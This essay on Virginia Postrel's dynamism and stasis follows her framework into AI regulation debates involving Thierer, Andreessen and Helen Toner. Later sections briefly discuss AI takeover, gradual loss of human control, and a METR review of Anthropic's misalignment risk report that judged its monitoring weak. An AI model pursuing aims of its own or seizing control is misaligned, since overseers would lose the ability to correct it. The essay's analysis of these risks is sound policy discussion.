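# Virginia Postrel's dynamism and stasis in debates about AI

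## What Postrel means by dynamism and stasis

Dynamism and stasis are the two sides of a political division that the American journalist Virginia Postrel proposed in the 1990s to replace left and right. A dynamist trusts open-ended trial and error, in which many people try things, rivals and customers judge the results, and society improves without anyone having planned the outcome. A stasist wants the future to be stable or under control. Postrel coined both nouns and explained them fully in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). In debates about AI, the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the investor Marc Andreessen use the ideas to argue against regulation, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has used them to criticise some AI safety proposals.

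Postrel came to the subject through magazines. After reporting for the Wall Street Journal and Inc., she joined Reason, a libertarian monthly, in 1986 and became its editor in 1989. Hersey notes in *Celebrating Progress and Combating Complacency* that Postrel has also been a columnist for the New York Times and The Atlantic. She has written three more books, on style, glamour and the history of textiles. She is now a contributing editor at Works in Progress, a mostly British magazine, and writes a Substack newsletter. In one issue, *Everyday Abundance* (2026), she announced a podcast on the innovations behind brushing one's teeth or getting dressed.

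### Two camps in 1990

Postrel's distinction between dynamism and stasis began with her reading of environmentalists. In C-SPAN's television interview *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999), she recalled going back to green theorists such as E. F. Schumacher, who wrote *Small Is Beautiful*, around the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day. She was more interested in their view of how societies ought to live than in their advice on air pollution. Their ideal of a steady state, a society that had stopped changing, struck her. She noticed the same ideal in attitudes to trade, and then asked herself what the opposite vision would be.

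In *The Ideology Shuffle*, published in the Washington Post on 1 April 1990, Postrel (1990) divided American politics into only two groups, "the proponents of economic dynamism and the advocates of stasis". The proponents of dynamism wanted growth, accepted the disruption that capitalism brings, and admired immigrant shopkeepers and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. The advocates of stasis called for limits, distrusted new technologies and saw the economy as zero-sum, so that one group could prosper only at another's expense. Postrel forecast that this split would define the major disputes of the coming decade, over trade, immigration, urban growth and above all the environment.

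The bolder half of her forecast concerned trade and immigration, because by her later account few people outside interest groups and a handful of specialists worried about either in 1990. By the time of the book, the coalitions she forecast had formed. In 1994 the nationalist conservative Pat Buchanan, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the antitechnology activist Jeremy Rifkin, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly all signed a letter against the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Three years later a similar alliance defeated a bill to extend the president's authority to negotiate trade agreements. One hard-right Florida congressman in that fight quoted job-loss figures from Public Citizen, Nader's group, until a reporter pointed out their source. In 1998 the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, balloted its members on whether to support a cut in net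 immigration to end US population growth. Several of the country's best-known environmentalists backed the measure, which put them on the same side as Buchanan. The members rejected it, 60 percent to 40.

These cases are hand-picked, and the immigration one has not lasted. In *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, Geoff Kabaservice (2025) interviewed her for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. She told him that groups like the Sierra Club had since purged their anti-immigration members because the left's wider agenda came to matter more to them. So people can return to the old left-right alliances. But the parties have also changed in ways that the left-right divide does little to explain. In 1990 Postrel credited the Republican Party with embracing dynamism as a fundamental principle. In 2025 she agreed when Kabaservice suggested that the enemies of the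 future were now in Donald Trump's White House.

### The technocrats change sides

Two years after the Post article, Postrel still described two camps. In Reason's *Dynamic Tension* (1992), Buchanan stands for cultural stasis and the Republican politician Jack Kemp for economic dynamism. By February 1997, the definition of stasis included planning. A magazine column from that month, reprinted in Reason's *The Future*, uses the word for a future "engineered according to a central blueprint". In the book, a year later, she divided the stasists into two groups.

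Reactionaries, in her sense, value stability. They want to bring back a real or imagined past and keep it unchanged, and they come from both left and right. Buchanan missed the world in which his father kept one job in one place all his life, while some radical greens looked back as far as the Stone Age. Technocrats value control. They like progress and often like technology, but they want both to follow a plan. Postrel's favourite symbol for them was Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign promise to build a "bridge to the twenty-first century". A bridge connects two known points, experts design it in advance, and nobody can move it afterwards. Her fuller example was Clinton's failed health care plan, which was so detailed that it fixed the ratio of specialists to primary care doctors.

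Postrel's category of "stasis" includes people who want change, but toward a fixed destination. *Progress and Its Enemies*, a Knowledge Problem essay written for the book's twenty-sixth year, explains that stasis in her sense is compatible with economic growth, provided that the process of change is known and predictable.

The revision changed which side many people fell on. In 1990, dynamism roughly meant wanting growth, so a planner who wanted more factories and rockets counted as a dynamist. By 1998 Postrel had defined dynamism as "evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation", which excludes planners, however fond they are of the future. In the Post article, for example, Kemp and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich represent their party's turn to dynamism. In the book, Postrel cites a passage Gingrich wrote in 1984, about shaping computer technology into a "coherent picture",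 as an example of classic technocratic style, though she adds that he had since grown more sceptical of planning.

Postrel told Kabaservice that her first version had no technocrats in it. Under that version, she said, today's progress and abundance movement, a loose alliance of libertarians and centre-left liberals who want more growth, building and invention, would have counted as dynamist. She left the listener to decide which version is better. The choice matters because someone who wants a new technology to succeed and also wants the state to steer it is a dynamist by the 1990 test and a stasist by the 1998 one.

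Postrel groups technocrats with reactionaries because reactionaries learn to use the regulatory tools that technocrats build. The book's main example is the silicone-gel breast implant. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped most sales of the implants, and its commissioner, David Kessler, argued that the law required "a positive demonstration of safety" from the makers. That is a strong form of the precautionary principle, the view that government may restrict a technology before anyone has proved harm. Postrel held that there was no scientific evidence that the implants caused serious illness, and that campaigners who disapproved of them had used a scientific agency for their own ends. She lists other tools that reactionaries can use in the same way, including environmental impact statements, urban planning law and antitrust suits. She does not count how often such tools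 serve their intended purpose, so her argument establishes that the danger exists but not how common it is.

Technocrats are also the group that can change sides. In an interview for The UnPopulist's *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?* (2022), Postrel called technocracy the norm in democratic politics. She said that reactionaries and dynamists both need technocratic allies, so in some ways "the technocrats decide who wins". In the late 1990s, she said, centre-left technocrats sided with dynamists over the internet, and attempts to restrict it mostly failed. She also warned that the three types are only a model and that most people combine all three. The same person may want looser rules for housing and tighter ones for drugs.

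### Why no planner knows enough

Postrel's case against expecting a competent planner to do better than a crowd of people trying things starts with where knowledge is. She pictures knowledge as a spreading elm, with a common trunk but most of the tree out in the branches, where each person knows things that others don't. Stasists, she told C-SPAN, picture it as a palm tree, with a big trunk that everybody shares and a few fronds of special knowledge at the top. If they were right, planning would be easy. Much of the knowledge in the branches of the elm is also tacit, meaning that people cannot put it fully into words. After ten years of editing Reason, Postrel said she could only partly explain what made a good Reason article.

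Postrel took the idea of dispersed knowledge from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, who compared a market to a telecommunications system for such knowledge. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose *Personal Knowledge* she read while researching *The Future and Its Enemies*.

Her story about the V-chip illustrates both. Congress wanted television ratings that a chip in the set could read, so that parents could block violent programmes. In the debates, everyone gave *Schindler's List* as the example of a film that the system should not keep from children. It became the first network broadcast to carry an M rating, the grade that the chip would block. Legislators could tell the film from *Terminator 2*, but they could not express the difference in a single label. Not all of them wanted to, and one congressman denounced the network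 for showing the film at all.

If nobody can know enough beforehand, people have to learn by trying things. Even the designers of Disneyland, which Postrel describes as hypercontrolled, learned this way. Walt Disney meant the Autopia ride to teach children the rules of the road, but they smashed all but six of its 36 cars, and the park rebuilt the ride to keep the cars in their lanes. People can learn from a failure only if they are free to point it out, and Postrel names two ways of doing so: criticism by expression, such as a bad review, and criticism by example, in which a rival who thinks she can do better competes.

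The correcting never ends, because each solution has faults that show up only in use. Postrel draws here on Henry Petroski, an engineering professor who wrote about the evolution of everyday objects, and she sums up the point as "Progress runs on discontent." She also took from the economist Paul Romer the idea that people can recombine existing ideas and materials in so many ways that the supply of possible improvements will not run out in practice.

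The lessons of a trial then have to reach people who took no part in it, and the book uses a bread machine to show how they can. A master baker's skill is partly in the hands, and making it explicit is hard, well-paid work that few people can do. Once someone has done it and built the result into a machine, the knowledge can spread easily, and people who could never match the baker can have the bread. Postrel returned in 2026 to this passage, which describes a world full of objects that contain more knowledge than any one person could hold. No central office had to collect that knowledge, and most of the people who use it never learn it.

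Postrel drew on the economist Mancur Olson, partly by way of Jonathan Rauch's book *Demosclerosis*, to explain why even dynamic systems stagnate. Olson argued that organised groups with a stake in present arrangements accumulate the power to block new ones. Postrel said in 1999 that the trouble comes from hard-working people who put their effort into stopping competition. She did not accept that consumer appetites undermine the system from within.

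All of this assumes mistakes that people can survive and correct, such as thirty wrecked toy cars. Postrel saw that this assumption was open to dispute, since she listed whether mistakes are "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation" among the questions dividing the two camps. Almost everyone would agree that mistakes are correctable when the subject is contact lenses or doughnut shops, both of which the book discusses.

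### The five dynamist rules

The longest chapter of Postrel's book is about rules. She looked at systems that learn (markets, science, computer programs that simulate evolution, buildings that people can adapt) and asked what their rules had in common. She found five features, which Reason published as a list. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) later compared them with ideas in AI policy.

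1. Dynamist rules let individuals and groups "act on their own knowledge". The decision stays with the person who can see the facts. Postrel's counterexample is the air bag: federal regulators required one in every car, and a driver who wanted to disconnect it out of fear or claustrophobia could not get permission.

2. They apply to "simple, generic units" that people can combine in many ways. Many zoning and building codes recognise homes and offices and nothing in between. Postrel put laws against working at home in the same class as broadcasting regulations, because the authors of both assumed that neither technologies nor tastes would change. By 1999 Reason's own editors were working from different cities over the internet.

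3. They allow commitments that are "credible, understandable, enduring, and enforceable". In the former Soviet Union, Postrel observed, people could not rely on the courts, so they dealt only with relatives and old acquaintances. That works up to a point, but an advanced economy needs deals between strangers.

4. They "protect criticism, competition, and feedback". Postrel complained that some readers took her to be in favour of all change. She expects many new ideas to be bad ones, which is why she wants critics and competitors to be free to go after them.

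5. They provide a general framework inside which people can set up more specific rules of their own, and these smaller rule sets compete. McDonald's does not want its franchisees experimenting with the french fries. A gourmet chef may cook a different dish every night. The same restaurant industry has room for both. Postrel later added a condition, that where rules are very prescriptive people must have a way to leave.

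Postrel distinguishes her three groups by the kind of rules they favor, in a passage on page 112 that DBx (2021) reproduces on the economics blog Cafe Hayek. Reactionaries want rules that ban change, technocrats want rules that control outcomes, and dynamists look for rules that let people form new bonds and invent new institutions.

All three want rules, and dynamist rules need a working state to enforce them, since a contract is not much of a commitment if no court will uphold it. Postrel told Kabaservice, "I'm not an anarchist," and described government as something that emerges wherever people live together, in better and worse versions. She thinks the most general rules, which she compared to a constitution in 2022, should be simple and rarely change, so that people can make long plans under them. She counts marriage and putting down roots in a town among the commitments that a dynamic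 society has to make possible. She also accepts some redistribution. Discussing the hand weavers who lost their living to the power loom, she told The UnPopulist that the looms had to go ahead, that the pain was real, and that a richer society can use redistribution to ease such transitions.

The five rules mostly concern the form law should take. They leave open which acts the law should forbid and how much evidence of harm a regulator needs before stepping in.

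## How techno-optimists use dynamism against AI regulation

The precautionary principle is one standard for how much evidence a regulator needs. Postrel attacked it around the turn of the century, mostly with medicine in mind. Adam Thierer later developed her criticism into a proposed default for AI law. Marc Andreessen named Postrel among the heroes of a manifesto in which he claims that slowing AI will cause deaths.

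### Precaution and the cloning fight

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, and Thierer quotes it in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). Participants there wanted precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where cause and effect "are not fully established scientifically". Their version is milder than the strong version that the FDA commissioner applied to breast implants.

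In *After Socialism*, a speech to the free-market Mont Pelerin Society, Postrel (1999) called the principle one of two tactics that stasists use against markets. She argued that people who apply it count a new idea's possible harms but not its possible benefits. They also ignore the harm of keeping things as they are and place no value on what people would learn by trying the idea. Her example was a conservative writer who objected when London deregulated the colour of its buses. He wrote that the loss of uniformly red buses was guaranteed, while the gain was only potential.

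Postrel's example of a green bus, which hurts nobody, shows that she took the precautionary principle to reach far beyond safety law. Her criticism fits the strong version of the principle better than the mild one, which lets a regulator weigh benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objected more carefully that, in the cases that matter, every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle gives no real guidance. His objection is a problem for both sides, because a rule of allowing whatever is in doubt has the same defect.

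The other stasist tactic Postrel described in her speech was the argument from externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a sale. She thought stasists were stretching it to cover other people's films and garage fronts. She accepted the argument for air pollution, but wanted remedies that disturbed markets as little as possible.

Her writing on biotechnology is more personal. In *Fatalist Attraction*, Postrel (1997) remembered Herbie, a bookstore colleague who died of cystic fibrosis in his twenties. In Herbie's day, the best hope was a prenatal test that would let parents abort an affected fetus. Twenty years later, researchers hoped to cure the disease with gene therapy. In the same *Reason* column, she criticized George Annas, a bioethicist who wanted "to put the burden of proof on scientists" to show why society needs a technology before proceeding. Postrel replied that society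 may not ask for medical advances, but individuals do. Her reply addresses who should choose but not how much risk they may take.

In 2001, the House of Representatives passed a bill to make it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to put a human cell nucleus into an egg, even to grow tissue for a patient. Jeremy Rifkin and two prominent conservatives, William Kristol and Francis Fukuyama, circulated a petition supporting the bill. Postrel collected replies for *Reason*, including one by Ron Unz, a Californian conservative, who recalled it in *The Forgotten Cloning Debate* (Unz, 2001). Two years earlier, she had cited him as someone who saw no need for a discovery process in schools.

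In her introduction to the replies in Reason's *Criminalizing Science* (2001), Postrel distinguished prohibition from regulation, arguing that the FDA can revise its rules as risks change, while the bill did not allow for revision. In Reason's *Making Medical Progress a Crime*, she wrote that "institutions, not technologies, create dystopias", citing *Brave New World*, whose society depends on a government that controls reproduction. In Reason's *Don't Impede Medical Progress*, she wrote that people could use almost any science for evil, and judged this particular misuse neither likely nor, in the long run, very threatening.

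In the last of these articles, Postrel also conceded that using cloning to conceive a child would at that stage be dangerous and unethical because of the high risk of birth defects. She saw "good arguments for establishing a temporary moratorium on reproductive cloning". So she could accept a pause on one dangerous use, provided that the underlying research stayed legal.

The ban never became law. Scientific American reported that a bipartisan coalition in the Senate blocked it. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, published by The New Atlantis, reports that when the Democrat Bart Stupak tried again in 2009, sixty Republicans and only two other Democrats cosponsored his bill. By then, the left-right alliance that had alarmed Postrel had mostly split along the usual party lines.

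Some of Postrel's arguments apply to AI almost unchanged. Delaying a useful AI tool, like delaying a drug, does harm that is hard to see, and a criminal statute about any fast-changing technique will go out of date. Her line about institutions applies less well, because in it she assumes that a technology does nothing until somebody decides to use it. AI agents fit that assumption badly because they carry out long tasks with little supervision.

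Consent is a bigger difference. A patient who tries a gene therapy agrees to the risk and bears most of it. An AI system that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms people who agreed to nothing. Gregory Stock, who sided with Postrel over cloning, acknowledged this limit in Reason's *Go Ahead and Clone*, where he argued that society could feel its way forward with reproductive technologies because they are unlike nuclear weapons. Anyone who applies his argument to an AI system therefore has to show that the system is more like a fertility treatment than a weapon. Postrel's own concession fits the same pattern, since a botched cloning would hurt a child who had no say in it.

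### From an outlook to a legal default

Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, draws the connection to Postrel himself. In a 2013 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he named *The Future and Its Enemies* as one of his two favourite technology policy books of the past half-century and said that both books had shaped all his work in the field. By 2016 he was relating her dynamism and stasis to his own contrast between "permissionless innovation" and the precautionary principle.

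Thierer's 2022 post on AI quotes Postrel once, for the idea that progress requires treating mistakes as correctable rather than as permanent disasters. Postrel clearly holds this view, so Thierer doesn't misrepresent her. But he states as a premise what her book lists as a question dividing dynamists and stasists, and this is the premise that most needs defending when the subject is AI.

Thierer adds to Postrel's ideas a legal default, the rule that applies when nobody has proved anything either way. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) describes a proposal for "unlawfulness by default", under which developers would have to show that an AI system is not harmful before releasing it. Permissionless innovation instead lets developers release the system and requires anyone who wants a restriction to prove the need for it, with a risk analysis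 that also counts the benefits people would lose. If the system then hurts someone, injury suits, product recalls and consumer protection rules apply afterwards.

Thierer gives several reasons for letting companies release products before regulators write rules. Companies improve their products by learning what goes wrong in use, and a ban on early use prevents this. Rules written in advance can target harms that never occur and miss others that do. They also tend to remain in force. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated. Some of those regulations, however, may not have needed revision.

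Thierer does allow exceptions. He wrote in 2022 that the most extreme precautionary controls are justified when the potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons justify such controls, and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may too. He also accepts limits on non-military nuclear and chemical technologies.

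The scope of Thierer's exception depends on the "or" in that list. If any one condition is enough, a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe justifies precaution, and the exception could cover the most advanced AI. If the harm must also be highly probable, the exception covers little beyond harms that have already happened. Thierer's examples suggest the narrower reading. He also became more guarded in endorsing precaution. In 2022 he called it "the right default" for autonomous weapons, and a year later he wrote only that some degree of it "may be required".

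Most of the AI bills he has opposed are nowhere near that line. Reason cites his count of more than 500 state bills to regulate AI. His publication list on the Technology Liberation Front includes a regularly updated compendium from January 2025 of bills promoted by a multistate group of AI policymakers, and a letter from over 20 groups opposing the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. In 2025 he also supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

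That moratorium fits Postrel's framework only in part. It would have protected companies' experiments but stopped state legislatures from trying their own, even though her fifth rule is to allow smaller, competing sets of rules. A defender could answer that state laws do not really compete if a developer has to obey all fifty states' laws at once.

By 2026, Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* had made a fuller legal version of the same argument. Dickinson cites Thierer and argues that lawmakers should rely on existing general law, because "Fraud is still fraud." He warns that new statutes tend to protect big companies. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson's preference for general, stable rules is close to Postrel's. Relying on existing law works best for harms like fraud, where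 the victim can sue afterward and the defendant can pay.

### Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto in October 2023. In place of footnotes, it has a list of "patron saints" whose work he recommends. The list includes Postrel, along with Hayek and Romer, whose ideas she used in her book. It also includes the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, whose 1909 manifesto called for the destruction of museums and libraries. Postrel told Kabaservice that her dynamism differs from modernist ideas of progress because it assumes that people want to keep parts of the past.

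The enemies Andreessen lists, which he says are ideas and not people, partly match Postrel's. They include de-growth, which belongs with her reactionaries, central planning, which belongs with her technocrats, and the precautionary principle. But he also lists "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Much of that is work companies choose to do or criticism outsiders publish, and Postrel's fourth rule protects such criticism.

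Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Postrel used similar language about cloning research in 2001, when she accused Congress and the White House of moving to "condemn millions of Americans to suffer and die". The reasoning is sound in that a delayed cure has victims, but the word "any" leaves out the lives that a delay might save. This count is one-sided in the opposite direction from the one Postrel complained of.

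Andreessen has also compared resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. The Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), replied in *The red flag (not that one)* that Parliament made those laws for steam traction engines and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. He added that Parliament abolished speed limits for cars in 1931. In 1934, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. A 30 mph limit in built-up areas followed in 1935, this time with enforcement, and road deaths fell by more than 10 percent in its first year. Britain now has fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year.

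Quiggin's history weakens the claim that slowing a technology always leads to more deaths. It is less of a problem for Thierer, who could describe it as trial and error in which the law was part of the correction. That correction was possible because Britain could count the deaths each year and change the rules.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible, is further from Postrel than Andreessen's reading list suggests. Two of its pseudonymous founders are also among the patron saints he names there. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, which gives progress a direction and makes speed the measure of success. Postrel's dynamism is open-ended and doesn't judge progress by its speed, so people who are free to experiment may decide to go slowly or to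 leave a technology alone.

The shared word also causes confusion about "American Dynamism", Andreessen Horowitz's name for its investments in companies that serve the national interest. Postrel told Kabaservice that the phrase has come to mean technology for national security and law enforcement, "the Palantir part of the world", after the data company that sells to armies and police forces. She isn't hostile to it, and said that military procurement has too many forms and procedures. She recalled Bobby Ray Inman, a veteran of national security posts, telling a conference that once nobody wants to make a mistake, no one can make a decision. But a defence ministry is still a single customer carrying out a plan, even when it buys better drones faster, and Postrel called this dynamism in the colloquial sense, less in the "precise Postrelian use".

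### Errors that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can correct it. When a chatbot invents a court case, people can usually do all three. A judge or an opposing lawyer finds the mistake, and the developer works on the next version. A hidden flaw in a model that thousands of companies use may go unnoticed until it has harmed all of them at once. If people lost control of an AI system more capable than they are, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

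The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the objection in 2002, in a passage Thierer quotes, writing that "[o]ur approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". Existential risks here are those that threaten humanity's survival. Thierer answers that even if permissionless innovation fails for such risks, it does not follow that precaution should be the default. He cites Bostrom's own later remark that stopping technological development would require something close to ending inventive activity everywhere. But Bostrom suggested limited restrictions rather than a halt, which would slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect people.

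Thierer next argues that such restrictions would not work, because governments will not give up a capability that their rivals are developing and code is far harder to track than uranium. He acknowledges that the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. But he says nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to treaties and how much to the cost of building bombs, and that material cost would not hold back software in the same way.

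The argument that AI hardware is easy to find was weak in 2023 and is weaker now. Thierer describes the "enormous computing capabilities" behind powerful AI, but relies on a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. They can do some, but training the most capable models takes data centres that cost billions and are more like uranium plants than home computers. The argument from rivalry between states is better because it does not depend on how easy the hardware is to find.

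He also argues that control brings its own dangers, as Sunstein's point about inaction would suggest. A worldwide ban might need mass surveillance or start a conflict between nations, and it could deprive people of technologies that reduce other risks. He wants constant communication between governments and developers, along with "soft law" (informal norms and agreements), instead of a global regulator. These are serious reasons to doubt a global ban, but they are weaker against narrower measures, which would need less surveillance and give up fewer benefits.

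Thierer's reply is strongest for the ordinary AI products that most bills concern, because people can survive and fix their errors, but the objection still stands for the most capable systems. His own test allows precaution against irreversible and catastrophic harm, and he leaves advanced AI out of that exception because he judges that nobody has shown such harm to be probable. For most technologies, critics can show that harm is probable by pointing to accidents, but to prevent an accident nobody could recover from, they would have to persuade a regulator beforehand with forecasts and laboratory tests. Thierer does not say how much evidence of that kind would be enough.

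## Which AI safety proposals count as stasist

Helen Toner read Postrel's book on Thierer's recommendation and found in it a better criticism of AI safety advocates than the ones their opponents were making. Her May 2025 essay first answers two common criticisms. Toner disputes that the advocates are anti-technology, because the ones she knows are nerdy early adopters who admire the industrial revolution. She also disputes that they are "safetyists" who want to remove every risk, whatever the tradeoffs. The field has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by weighing expected results, and whose members like bets with a small chance of a huge benefit.

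Toner thinks the wish for control is what really bothers the critics. Somebody can love technology and take large risks but still want one body to decide how AI develops, as Postrel's technocrats would. Toner applies "stasist" to some AI safety policies and to a mood in parts of the field, but says AI safety is not inherently stasist. Her evidence is mostly her own experience of the people involved, so it shows that these ideas circulate but not how many people hold them.

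### Surveillance, single projects and licences

Her first example is Bostrom's philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Any science student could then have destroyed a city, and some eventually would have done so.

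Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, states cannot reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He writes that a general defence against inventions like the easy bomb would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the discovery was made.

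Toner calls Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" her least favourite paper on existential risk and says it is hard to get more stasist. But Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, and he lists narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as background checks in some biology labs and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Those would still limit who may experiment, but they would restrict freedom far less than watching everybody. Toner grants that she cannot tell how far Bostrom meant to prescribe anything. She objects more to the paper's influence, because she hears much of the field repeat its assumption that only top-down control can handle dangerous technology.

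People often ask her what she would do instead. She concedes that if black balls are real, humanity is probably finished. But many technologies may be dark grey, with a danger that depends on the society around them, and treating them all as black means accepting the harm of total control in worlds that never needed it. This is a good argument against making surveillance the default, but it doesn't help determine whether superhuman AI is grey or black.

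Other stasist habits are less dramatic. AI safety researchers long assumed that the world would be safer with few leading AI projects, perhaps only one. A handful of developers could coordinate more easily if they came close to human-level AI before anyone knew how to make it do what its makers intend, and a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. The drawback, in Postrel's terms, is that a single project has no rival to show it a better way. Some researchers also ask one another for a "theory of victory", an end state from which to plan backwards, which fixes the destination in advance, as Clinton's bridge does. Toner finds this reasonable up to a point, but most of the theories she has heard end with one project building the decisive AI and put off the question of what happens next.

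Toner had already argued at length against another of her examples in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models that could be misused, and building in technical safeguards. Toner agrees that the danger is real, but objects that the cost of matching any given level of ability falls fast, even though the best models cost more to train each year. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later.

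A government can monitor the frontier, where only a few organisations can afford to work. But to make sure that no novice ever gets an AI's help in making smallpox, it has to monitor more machines every year. Toner compares this with a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large plot of soil. Her distinction settles part of the argument over whether AI resembles uranium, because frontier training does but last year's capabilities don't. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation, which had a real physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

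Toner would prepare for dangerous AI abilities during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when an ability first appears and when everybody has it. Power companies could repair their software, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for DNA. This is a dynamist way to prepare because much of the work would fall to local governments, startups and other people who know their own weak points. She would lengthen the buffer with limited delays. She admits that it may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that her approach doesn't deal with an AI system that tries to take control.

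Licensing is the example that stayed in discussion longest. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement. One option was to require a licence to deploy or even develop the most advanced models. They also warned against overregulation. Toner, whom they thank for her comments, recalls that people worried about existential risk nonetheless made licensing their standard recommendation for months. In August 2023 she helped to run two workshops on how a licence could work. The conclusion was that it wasn't feasible, at least at that time.

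Licensing fits Postrel's complaint that stasis "asks people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions". Anderljung and colleagues wanted it anyway, because a model may be in use everywhere by the time a regulator is sure it is dangerous. Their rules would therefore cover models that *could* be dangerous. They admitted that their definition of such models was too imprecise for a law. Postrel's argument about knowledge applies here, since officials would be judging abilities that nobody had yet observed. But the paper also recommends disclosure, whistleblower protection and outside scrutiny, which suit a dynamist well, so Postrel's distinction works better on single proposals than on the people who make them.

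### AI as a threat to dynamism

Toner expects many safety advocates to answer that dynamism is no use if all the humans are dead or powerless, and she agrees. The second half of her essay therefore treats advanced AI as a danger to dynamism. An AI takeover would end open-ended trial and error by people, and so would a group of humans who used AI to seize and keep power. People might also end it gradually by handing over one decision after another until they lose control.

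This argument works only if dynamism includes human agency, which Toner adds to Postrel's definition. She notes that Postrel "doesn't write directly about this", but infers from the book that Postrel would not celebrate a world where rich corporations invent and compete while most people cannot take part. Without this addition, a thriving economy of AI firms with no people in it could count as dynamic, because Postrel's own definition requires only variation, feedback and adaptation. Toner writes in a footnote that dynamism without human agency leads to the e/acc ideal, which she describes with Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland with no children".

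The condition is harder to apply than to accept. If each company hands its purchasing to an AI system because the system does it better, each acts on its own knowledge, as Postrel's first rule allows, but together their choices could leave people with little say over the economy. Toner identifies this gradual loss of control as a threat but does not say which rule would stop it.

She argues that if a government prevented an AI takeover by handing all power to a single project, it would still have ended dynamism. She credits Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became a public critic of it, with helping to get "concentration of power" onto the AI safety field's lists of existential risks. Jeremy Howard, who comes from outside the field, considers centralised power a worse danger than a misaligned superintelligence.

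### Safety policies under the five rules

Toner says she doesn't really have solutions, but she finds several existing policies that fit Postrel's five rules. Transparency requirements, which make AI companies publish what they know about their models, give people information to act on, make the companies' promises easier to check and inform criticism. She says whistleblower protections do the same. Independent auditing helps make commitments credible and could also serve as one of the smaller sets of rules described in Postrel's fifth rule. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, let many more people use, test and study AI.

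She makes one exception, for "precautionary friction" before a developer openly releases a frontier model. She calls the exception narrow, and it does cover few models, but they are the ones people argue about most. Her reason is the familiar one that some mistakes can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own website, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

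Toner also favours defensive accelerationism, the idea of building protective technologies first, though she can't easily place it under any of Postrel's five rules. That may be because the rules describe how laws should treat inventors, while defensive accelerationism is advice about what to invent.

Recent audits of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give some idea of what outside criticism can achieve. Researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for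 confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read an internal version, which included examples that ordinary readers of the public one could not see. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's report, so they could judge its argument but could not look for what the company had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

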